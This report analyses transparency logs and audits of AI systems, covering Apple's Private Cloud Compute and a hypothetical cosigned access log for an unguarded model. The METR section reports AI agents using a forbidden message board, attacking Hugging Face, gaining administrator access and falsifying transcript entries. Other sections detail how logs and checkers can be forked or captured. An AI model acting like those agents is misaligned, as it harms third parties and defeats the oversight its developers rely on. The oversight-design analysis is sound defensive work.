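Some AI requests are too demanding for a phone, so an iPhone sends them to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. A server has to decrypt a request to answer it. Apple promises that the server will then delete it, and lets the phone confirm which software the server is running before it sends anything. Under the design in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone works through these steps:

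1. It receives a list of servers that are probably free.
2. It validates each server's certificate. Apple issues the certificate after inspecting the hardware, and an observer from outside the company monitors the inspection.
3. It checks the server's attestation, a signed report containing hashes of the software that the server is running. Apple calls these hashes measurements.
4. It confirms that the measurements match a release in Apple's append-only log.
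5. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

Like the gate in front of the unguarded model, the phone does not proceed without a log entry. But the entries describe software, and Apple designed the servers to keep no record of users' requests.

Anyone can read the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use them to list the releases, verify that the log is consistent, download a release and run it in a virtual machine. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation doesn't cover.

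Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. If it logged a release on 1 March, researchers might see only the release's measurements until 30 May. Apple couldn't substitute a more benign version in the meantime, because its hashes wouldn't match the log, but phones could be sending requests to a release that no outsider had examined.

Outsiders have found discrepancies without Apple's help. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and confirmed that it validates the servers' attestations. Apple's published source code checks the signature on one kind of token that authorises requests, but the live service accepted these tokens after the researchers overwrote the signatures with zeros. The flaw didn't let an attacker bypass authorisation or the log, but it shows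 that reading Apple's published code isn't enough to learn how the running service behaves.

A logged release can also do something its users wouldn't want. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built two small servers that process photographs and logged the measurements of both. Both servers passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. This shows why someone has to read the software behind a log entry. The servers modeled Apple's system, but the experiment is not evidence that Apple keeps anything. Husain and Nguyen built their log once, before the test, so they didn't study split views either.

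### Whether Apple could show one phone a different log

Suppose someone at Apple wants to read Bob's requests. They build a version of the server software that copies the requests, and add its measurements to a branch of the log that only Bob's phone receives. Researchers still see a branch without the doctored release.

The attacker still has to get Bob's request to the doctored server. Apple makes this difficult by removing anything that identifies the user from the request's routing information and by sending the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. To steer requests by address, an attacker would need to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer, which offers servers to the phone. Without steering requests this way, the doctored server would have to handle requests from many people, whose phones would all need to accept the false branch.

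This protection depends on the relay's operator staying honest. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Meta's comparable service for summarising WhatsApp messages. It judged targeted attacks infeasible, assuming Meta did not collude with a third party such as Fastly or Cloudflare. Cloudflare also audits WhatsApp's key log.

Hiding Bob's identity makes a split view harder to use against him, but it doesn't confirm that his phone has the same log as everyone else's. The research tools can't confirm this by themselves either, because they test only the branch that Apple served to the researcher's Mac.

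Apple's announcements don't show whether the phone makes such a check. They don't mention it storing its last checkpoint, verifying consistency proofs or requiring an outsider's cosignature. The details should be in Apple's security guide, which, according to ConductAtlas, has a chapter on release transparency and an appendix on communicating with the log. The announcements alone don't establish whether anything would stop Apple from showing one phone a different log.

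Apple has considered split views outside Private Cloud Compute. It says in *Advancing iMessage security* that users' devices verify consistency proofs for its log of iMessage keys and can detect split views. Apple also forbids the certificate logs that its devices trust from presenting conflicting views to different parties. When Apple released its research tools for Private Cloud Compute, a user named kfreds wrote in the forum thread *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* that they hoped Apple would consider adding witness cosignatures. This suggests that the Private Cloud Compute log had none at the time, though a forum comment is weak evidence.

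Bob might be able to uncover a fork himself, since Dittmar and colleagues note that users can review transparency logs on their own devices. If his phone listed a release missing from a researcher's copy of the log, comparing the two would reveal the fork. As with WhatsApp, though, someone would first have to suspect a problem and look.

Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. It has released the source code, but Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs and compare the results with what it ships. Ayer does this kind of check on the Go toolchain. If a developer wrote its own gate, its auditors would have the same problem unless they could reproduce the gate's software.

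### The hardware ledger and the EY report

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. The software log identifies approved programs, and the ledger identifies the machines that are supposed to run them. Apple introduced the ledger to reduce the risk that someone tampers with or replaces a machine before it enters service.

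Apple added a second safeguard for parts that could leak users' data if an attacker controlled them. Their attestations must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who can forge one vendor's evidence still needs the other's. Husain and Nguyen observe that this also makes users depend on more companies. Apple is still the only company that approves the software.

The announcement doesn't say who outside Apple can read the hardware ledger, or whether phones check it. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer and update its security guide later in the year. If only Apple reads the append-only ledger, it would protect Apple against its suppliers but give users little protection against Apple.

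The system's appointed outside auditor is the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY). EY's examination, which Apple commissioned, covered how Apple checked servers and issued their certificates in the year to 30 April 2026. Each server has to pass five checks, and Apple's software compares the server's measurements with approved values from the log. EY concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective.

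EY's opinion is narrow and doesn't cover the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or Apple's wider cybersecurity programme. EY didn't examine physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers, and its report covers a period that ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. Only Apple, members of its research device programme and certain business customers may rely on the report.

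EY's examination tested whether Apple followed its own procedures for admitting servers. That is useful, but it did not make EY a witness or a monitor. The phone can accept a checkpoint without EY's signature, and EY's conclusion about the past year's certificates could be correct even if Apple showed Bob a false branch.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

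The investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which also set the dates they would cover. They had no fee but accepted help in other forms:

| | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI's offices | Six days over three visits, between 29 July and 16 August |
| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main board |
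| Transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning |
| Computing | About $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models |
| Model for the analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents involved |
| Model that made up about 95% of the agents | No access |
| OpenAI's own systems | No direct access, but METR could ask for data |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth |

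OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore could not run new experiments on the model's behavior.

The first visits show that an outside check depends heavily on who selects the records. METR initially worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as a result, and it credits OpenAI for being forthcoming.

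That cooperation made the investigation possible but also made METR dependent on the company it was investigating. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the credits and raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute. METR found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that the model had given a misleading account of agents like itself.

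OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Even an unpaid auditor has a reason to be tactful if it depends on companies to invite it. METR writes that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

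### Whether METR could prove the records complete

A critic of the investigation argues that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's can prove that the transcripts were complete and unaltered. METR's account supports this claim about its own report.

To estimate how much of the activity it had, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most of their transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, so METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the total. Some agents had also communicated outside the board.

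METR also knew that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy of the message board but couldn't rule that out, because OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran the board.

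OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. However, METR had no earlier hash of the files to test that statement against.

The random sample can still reveal large omissions. If the agents that wrote a tenth of the messages had been missing from the transcripts, METR would have expected about ten of its 100 sampled messages to have no matching transcript. A small omission would be much harder to notice. An agent that wrote 60 of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages would have only about a 9% chance of appearing in the sample. OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so in principle it could have removed an agent from both.

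Readers can't use METR's report to test the other half of the critic's claim, because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and the agreed scope excluded checking it.

If outsiders had cosigned hashes of the transcripts as OpenAI recorded them, METR could have verified that nobody had edited them since. But the falsified entries would still have passed that check, because they were already false when the system recorded them. Similarly, if an executive borrowed a colleague's account, the access-log entry would name the wrong person and still pass.

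Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found that the transcripts matched this account from outside OpenAI. An attack on another company leaves traces that the AI developer does not control, but an executive who uses a model inside the developer's own offices may leave none, so the access log could be the only record.

### Who could check an access log now

Several organisations already have some of the necessary skills. Cloudflare and Trail of Bits sign checkpoints for Signal, and METR has read an AI developer's internal records. NCC Group (2025) has reviewed the transparency log of Google's Private AI Compute, another service for processing private requests. But none of the organisations that sign checkpoints continuously has shown that it can interpret how a frontier model is used. An access log's auditor would need both skills, or the developer would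 need to appoint different organisations for the two jobs.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance that an audit of an AI developer might provide:

- **Level 1** is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information and requires less reliance on the company's statements. They propose it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
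- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A split view is deception by the company, so an auditor working at today's level could easily miss one. Cosigning could block it without the access that level 4 requires. But to decide whether an executive had a good reason to use the unguarded model at 23:50, an auditor would still need the deep access to staff, systems and governance records that Brundage and colleagues want.

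They also found that developers usually grant non-public access under individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR published the main terms of its engagement with OpenAI, but OpenAI still set the dates and could redact the report.

To make auditors more independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. A similar rule might have delayed Sweet's move from the PCAOB to KPMG until his inspection lists were out of date, but it wouldn't have stopped Wada from leaking inspection information to a friend by phone.

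There is less agreement on who should pay auditors. Apple commissioned EY, while METR took no fee but accepted credits that only OpenAI could provide in that form. Brundage and colleagues say developers and auditors should urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Gujarat's central pool for paying auditors is one example, though researchers tested it only alongside other changes.

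There are also too few qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues worry that expanding quickly could lower standards. They propose an accreditation programme and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. As in the KPMG case, the overseer's own staff could leak its inspection plans. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an auditor who lacks the expertise could subcontract or form a consortium. That could improve the quality of an audit but leave fewer independent checkers, for example if a log's two auditors relied on the same subcontractor to read the entries.

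Their authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models and could gain work from a larger market. The judgement that the highest levels are out of reach is more persuasive because it limits what these organisations can sell.

### What developers have to report about internal use

Current rules give regulators some information about how developers use their own models, mainly through reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, compares California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the paper, all three require frontier developers to make and carry out plans for managing risks from internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

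Developers often use their most capable models for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A regulator could learn from such a report who is allowed to use the model and how the developer watches for misuse, but the report wouldn't prove what happened in a particular session.

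The company that writes the report also controls the records behind it. The requirements that Maheshwari and colleagues describe don't include giving outsiders a cosigned log to check those records against, so a developer could leave the executive's session out of its report without forking a log.

Different regulators could also receive different accounts. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single format that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and Europe, which would make the reports easier to compare. But they intend the indicators of insider threats, the part most relevant to a rogue executive, mainly for confidential submission to regulators. The public couldn't see those sections, so the regulators would have to compare them.

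## An access log checked by a regulator and two auditors

An access log that outsiders check could make a developer's records of internal use harder to falsify. The log in this section is hypothetical, and the analysis is this report's own except where it cites a source.

The developer operates the log. A regulator, auditor A and auditor B each receive the entries and cosign the checkpoints. A gate controls access to a model without guardrails. A court or legislature may later use the log to establish who was given access.

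### Whom a split view would deceive

When someone forks a certificate log, the main victim is a browser user who has probably never heard of it. In a fork of the access log, the true entry goes to the gate, which the developer runs, and the false version goes to the regulator and the auditors. This fork is easier to catch because its victims are the checkers, who know about the risk and can compare what they received.

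Whether the developer needs a second version at all depends on the gate:

| What the gate needs before it opens | Easiest way for the developer to hide a session |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the log | Leave the session out and show everyone the same log |
| A promise to log the session later | Break the promise and blame an outage |
| An inclusion proof and a checkpoint with only the developer's signature | Fork the log |
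| An inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough cosignatures | Capture some checkers, describe the session falsely, or run the model somewhere without a gate |

*AuditWeave* (2026), a design for recording AI-assisted work, assumes honest recording, so it couldn't expose an omitted session. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) is closer to what a gate would need. For each request, its software confirms that it has safely stored the record of an AI policy decision. But the paper calls this a local evidence mechanism, and it has no gossip or witness protocol, so an operator could still keep two versions of the log.

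Even a strict gate controls only one way to reach the model, because someone with a copy could run it on other machines. The disclosures about computing power that Forethought wants could expose large unlogged projects. If a developer with 100,000 AI chips secretly trained a model on 10,000 of them for a month, a tenth of its capacity would be unexplained. Running the unguarded model on eight chips for three hours would use 0.001% of a day's capacity, which nobody would notice.

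A court faces a different risk because it examines the log years later. If it accepts a checkpoint with only the developer's signature, the developer can write a new log just before the hearing, with any history it likes and every hash correct. The court therefore needs the cosignatures made at the time and a reliable list of the checkers' public keys on that date. It should also apply the gate's signing policy, or the developer could show it a version that the gate would have refused.

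### Capture under four signing policies

The results below follow from Möller's rule for dishonest witnesses. The fourth checker in the 3-of-4 policy is an outside witness that does not read entries. A captured checker will sign both versions of the log or refuse to sign, whichever its ally prefers.

| Policy | None captured | One captured | Two captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2: regulator and auditor A | Split view fails; no stalling | Split view fails; can stall | Split view succeeds; can stall |
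| 2-of-3: regulator and both auditors | Split view fails; no stalling | Split view succeeds; cannot stall | Split view succeeds; can stall |
| 3-of-3: regulator and both auditors | Split view fails; no stalling | Split view fails; can stall | Split view fails; can stall |
| 3-of-4: the same three and an outside witness | Split view fails; no stalling | Split view fails; cannot stall | Split view succeeds; can stall |

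The 2-of-3 policy looks like a sensible compromise, but a single captured checker defeats it. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker has a 5% chance of being captured and is offline 1% of the time, all independently:

| Policy | Chance that the developer can fork the log | Hours a year without enough signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 88 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 174 |
| 2-of-3 | 14% | 3 |
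| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 260 |
| 3-of-4 | 1.4% | 5 |

On these figures, requiring two signatures from three checkers is almost three times as risky as requiring one signature from a single checker, because the developer can approach three organisations and needs to capture only one. The KPMG case suggests that captures would not be independent, which would make the low percentages too optimistic.

Requiring unanimity gives each checker a veto. That stops a fork, but a contract dispute or a government order could lock the developer out of its own model. In the example, the gate would be shut for about 11 days a year. The developer would understandably ask for an emergency override, which an executive with something to hide would then use.

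The two policies also fail differently. If a checker withholds its signature under 3-of-3, everyone can see that it is missing, even if they can't tell why. Under 2-of-3, a captured checker that signs both versions can open the gate with valid signatures and no warning to anyone. The visible failure seems better for a log that exists to expose abuse by powerful insiders.

The developer could require all three signatures only for the unguarded model and two for ordinary use, so that a shutdown would affect few people. The three-signature rule would still block a fork of the unguarded sessions if one checker were captured, even if readers accepted checkpoints with two signatures, because both honest checkers would already have signed the gate's version. A grace period like Signal's would also reduce shutdowns, but a fork could then last as long as the grace period.

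### When the honest checker doesn't read the entries

A successful fork doesn't necessarily hide the session from every honest checker. Suppose the policy is 2-of-3 and the developer has captured auditor A. The developer takes the true checkpoint, (4, R4), to A and B, and the false one, (4, R4*), to A and the regulator. The regulator reads four harmless entries, but B receives the executive's session. If B reads the session and asks the regulator about it, they will discover the fork.

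The plan works much better if B checks only hashes, perhaps because its contract doesn't pay for more. B's signature then helps open the gate, and no honest person reads the entry. The developer would get the same result by sending B checkpoints promptly and delaying the entries, if B signs without them.

If all three checkers read everything before signing, the developer must capture two of them to hide the session completely when two signatures are required, and all three when three are required. But reading before signing would delay every session, so the two-stage signing that Syta and colleagues suggested would be more practical, with the second signature due within a day.

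Now suppose the policy is 3-of-3, the developer has captured the regulator and auditor A, and B is an honest witness that reads nothing. The developer can't fork the log, but it doesn't need to, because the regulator and A can read the executive's session and say nothing. B still helps preserve evidence, because it would refuse to sign if the developer removed or rewrote the entry. A new regulator or a court could then find the entry later if the developer kept the data.

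### Comparing one root hash

Two honest checkers on different sides of a fork can expose it with a phone call. The regulator reads out the root hash for the four-entry log, R4*, and auditor B finds that it doesn't match R4. They then exchange their signed checkpoints, which prove the fork without revealing any log entries.

The regulator and the two auditors need to compare the whole root hash, which is usually 64 characters long. If they compared only the first eight characters, the developer could make those match on two different branches of the log by changing the random value it mixes into an entry and recalculating the root. Trying about 65,000 versions of each branch would give it a good chance of finding a matching pair.

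The regulator and auditors also need checkpoints of the same size, or a consistency proof. It would be simpler for them to agree to compare each day's last checkpoint before noon and count a missing one as a failure.

Checkers can detect a split view by comparing hashes over the phone only if the gate's policy forces at least one honest checker to sign the version the gate receives. If the gate accepts one signature and the developer has captured auditor A, the developer can get A to sign the true version and show the regulator and auditor B the same false one. The regulator's and B's hashes will then match every day. The same attack works under a 2-of-3 policy if two checkers are captured, since those two can sign the gate's version without the honest one.

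The missing evidence is then the checkpoint stored in the gate, which an inspector could read and compare with the regulator's. The inspection would have to be unannounced, and the gate's hardware would have to prevent the developer from replacing the checkpoint beforehand.

### Inspection on the developer's premises

The phone call may also be impossible if the checkers can see the log only at the developer's offices. Outside researchers already examine AI companies onsite, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes six weeks of onsite work on OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company with "scoped rules of access".

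These teams study how models behave rather than who used them, but their terms suggest what an auditor of an access log might have to accept. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Apollo Research's account of what it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

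Those terms are reasonable for a research report but could be disastrous if they covered checkpoints. If a root hash counted as confidential, auditor A would need the developer's permission to read it to auditor B. The contracts for an access log should say that checkpoints and cosignatures are never confidential, and that checkers may exchange them without telling the developer.

The checkers also need their own computers. If two auditors used the developer's computers, each could see a different log while the developer's software reported that every proof was valid. Goyal, Cen and Ho ran a loosely similar experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks to detect when a developer had answered a query with a model's response to a different input. Access to the model's inner layers mattered more than extra queries or computing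 power. They used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to frontier models, but it gives some reason to doubt that an auditor can make up for poor access by asking more questions.

Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have a lot of access with many outside auditors who have more independence but less access. An access log can use both approaches. Auditors could read secret entries onsite while their servers elsewhere received, checked and signed each checkpoint, so the signing keys would stay offsite.

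The law can also leave the regulator and the auditor with different documents. Illinois has the only American AI law that requires outside audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Auditors must get all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions, according to Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

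But DLA Piper found nothing in the law that explicitly gives any state body the right to see an unredacted audit report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. A regulator holding a redacted copy couldn't tell whether the developer had later changed the full one. If the auditor published a hash of the full report on the day the audit finished, a court that obtained the developer's copy could check whether it had been changed since.

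### Outside witnesses who see no entries

The easiest way to get more than three checkers is to add witnesses that never see the entries.

With four such witnesses, a 5-of-7 policy would block a fork even if the developer captured the regulator and one auditor, and it would keep working if any two of the seven went offline. But a developer that captured the regulator and both auditors could fork the log.

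Adding witnesses does not increase the number of readers, and it can make it easier to leave out an honest reader. The developer could get five signatures from the four outside witnesses and captured auditor A, while telling auditor B that a server problem had delayed its copy. The gate should therefore also require each of the three readers to have recently confirmed that it has all the entries. This gives the readers a veto again, though a one-day grace period would make it less disruptive.

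The witnesses must be under separate control. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortcut in which a developer rents machines from several cloud companies and treats each as an independent party. The developer still administers all of them, so anyone who steals its credentials controls the whole system. An AI developer that set up its own witnesses this way would already have that control.

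In the surveyed deployments, the alternative usually took a lot of work. Organisations with no common release process had to test and debug a system together, and Meta initially took months to add each advertiser to a shared measurement system. Witnessing should be easier because witnesses already exist, follow a common protocol and don't need to run anything written by the AI developer.

Dauterman and colleagues also propose running each party's program on secure hardware that reports which code it is using, with a log of code changes that users can check. The hardware would come from different manufacturers so that one flaw doesn't affect every party. But they acknowledge that this gives only limited protection if the developer is the attacker and can still update the code. An access log has to guard against the developer, so each witness should control its own updates.

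### Foreign and rival witnesses

A regulator meant to restrain the developer might instead help it. Forethought lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. If a president and a chief executive worked together, the president could put pressure on the regulator and on any auditor in the country, and all three checkers could fail together.

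Recent events show how much a government can control what its AI testers tell the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told the US government's AI testing centre to pause public reports on the models it reviews. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the government would share its new framework for evaluating advanced models only with participating companies. Neither report suggests that anyone falsified a review, but outsiders would struggle to notice if a regulator under such instructions had stopped doing its job.

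Foreign witnesses would be outside that government's direct control. Suppose three of them join the regulator and the two auditors, and the gate requires signatures from any two in each group of three. To fork the log, the developer would need to capture at least one checker in each group, so capturing all three domestic checkers wouldn't be enough. No single checker could stall the log. Sigsum's policy format already supports such groups.

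A flat k-of-n policy would need many more organisations for similar protection. It would need seven signatures from ten checkers to block a fork when three are captured and to keep working if those three refused to sign. An allied regulator has little reason to stall the log, though, since that would lock out the developer it wants to help.

Foreign checkers still need access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models. A witness asks for much less than an institute that wants to test a model, so a developer has less reason to object, but it could still refuse foreign witnesses if no law or contract required it to accept them.

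Two foreign witnesses acting together could also shut the gate, perhaps during an international crisis. A government may not accept that for a model its own military uses. It might agree to foreign witnesses whose signatures the gate doesn't require, but they could only help detect a fork afterwards.

Rival developers have the skill to run a witness and a motive to catch a competitor. They could only be witnesses, because reading the entries would reveal trade secrets. If two companies witnessed each other's logs, each might hesitate to report a problem that would bring stricter rules for both. Signing two versions of a log would still be risky for a rival, because it would leave proof and the two companies might not stay on good terms.

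None of these witnesses can stop a government and a developer from bypassing the gate together. The developer could run the model on another machine while the official log kept growing normally. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that safeguards may still deter someone who doesn't yet see a clear opportunity.

### Newspapers and blockchains

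The developer could also publish its root hash where nobody can easily change it later. A line in a newspaper's classified section would be enough. Thousands of libraries and households would then have copies of the same 64-character hash, and the regulator and auditors could look it up without speaking to one another.

*AuditWeave* explains that whoever controls a log's storage could change a record and recalculate every hash after it, unless an outside party held an earlier hash. It leaves publishing hashes to future work. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for the audit trails of AI agents, which it calls "on-chain anchoring".

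Root hashes printed in a newspaper would be especially useful to a court. If someone stole the checkers' old signing keys in 2031 and used them to forge a 2027 log with valid signatures, the court could compare the forged log's root hash with the one printed in 2027. A regulator allied with the forger couldn't help much, because it couldn't recall every copy of the newspaper.

But printing the hash in a newspaper would not by itself expose the executive's session. The gate opens at 23:50 using the true version, the paper prints R4* the next morning, and the regulator finds that its copy matches. To reveal the fork, someone must compare the printed hash with the gate's checkpoint. The gate could do this if it stayed closed until the developer supplied a consistency proof between the gate's stored checkpoint and the printed one. The developer would then have to reset the gate after every hidden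 session, so the auditors would need to know about every reset.

A blockchain is faster and easier for software to read. But anyone can usually publish data on it, so the developer could post the false root at the address the auditors watch and the true root somewhere else. The rules would have to name one place and allow one root for each period. Zhou's contract for Sigstore goes further by rejecting any checkpoint that doesn't extend the last one. The gate would still need a trustworthy connection to the blockchain, which the developer might control.

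If the developer deletes the log entries, a court can use the root hash to establish that a log existed but not what it contained. At least one auditor, preferably in another country, should therefore keep a complete encrypted copy. The decryption key could be split between the auditor and a court so that neither can read the copy alone.

### Hiding how much people use the model

If the log size in a public checkpoint rose from 400,000 entries to 409,000 overnight, when it usually rose by 500, a rival or foreign intelligence service would know that something had happened. Even ordinary figures would show trends and busy hours. If AI agents create entries too, the difference in log growth between working hours and nights or holidays might reveal how closely human staff supervise them.

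In a 2026 online discussion about logging AI agents, one objection to publishing hashes of a company's records was that outsiders could count the records. One answer was to publish hashes of random data as well, to hide the number of real ones. Another was to publish a short signed commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened, without revealing the log's size. The company could later disclose one entry with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry belonged to the log and that the log had only grown, without revealing anything else.

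Publishing every 50 milliseconds would produce 1,728,000 commitments a day, 1,200 times the daily limit that Valsorda set for his keyserver on the Witness Network. Existing witnesses also couldn't check these commitments, because their protocol depends on knowing the log's size. An access log of human sessions doesn't need to publish that often, and padding would work with ordinary witnesses.

Suppose the developer adds exactly 2,000 entries every hour. If people start 1,340 sessions in an hour, it adds 660 dummy entries, so the log always grows by 48,000 entries a day. The gate would have to wait up to an hour for the next checkpoint, so the developer might instead add 34 entries a minute. If more people wanted access than the quota allowed, the rest would have to wait, or the developer would have to raise the quota and reveal that use had grown.

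The developer could also hide the executive's session by recording it as a dummy entry. To prevent this, the gate must reject inclusion proofs for dummies, and the auditors must be able to open every dummy and confirm that it is empty. Padding hides the number of real entries only from outside witnesses and the public, since anyone who reads the entries can count the real ones.

Another objection in the discussion was that published hashes might help an attacker if someone broke the hash function years later. This risk matters less if the public receives only root hashes, because a root contains no entry and the hashes beneath it remain private. The risk is still a reason to publish no more than the checkers need.

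A fixed schedule protects privacy and also lets anyone notice a missing checkpoint. If one is due every minute, the developer can't explain a gap by saying that nobody used the model.

An allied regulator could ignore the gap. A fixed schedule doesn't prevent a fork, because the developer can just as easily pad two versions of the log.

### Deadlines and alarms

A checker that falls behind helps the developer as much as one that sees a false version of the log. Deadlines can prevent this if missing one has a consequence. For example, the gate could close when a checkpoint is an hour old, when a reader hasn't confirmed for a day that it has all the entries, or when an auditor's signed verdict on the past week is late.

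The one-hour deadline limits how long a fork can last without new signatures, but it doesn't limit the damage. In 59 minutes, an executive could copy the model to another machine or start an agent on a task that continues after the gate closes. The gate would need to end open sessions and block copying as well as refuse new users. Very short deadlines would cause many false alarms, and people who see them every week will probably stop investigating.

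The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* lets witnesses keep their refusals private, so an access log's witnesses should have to publish any request in which the developer signed a checkpoint that didn't extend the previous one. They could also publish every signature they make, as Syta and colleagues recommended. Sigsum keeps a public record of signatures, partly so that people can discover when someone has forced a signer to sign false data. A witness under pressure from its government needs the same protection.

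The law may not treat any of this as an incident. Goyal and colleagues write that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. A forked log that had not yet led to harm would probably fall outside that definition. Legislators would have to make the missed deadline or the conflicting checkpoint reportable in itself.

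An alarm that goes only to the regulator fails if the regulator is allied with the developer. The gate could also send it to both auditors, the foreign witnesses and a legislative committee with members from more than one party. The message could contain only a time and two conflicting checkpoints, which reveal no names and have signatures anyone can verify. The developer might still block the gate's connection, so the recipients should expect a signed message every hour and treat a missing one as an alarm.
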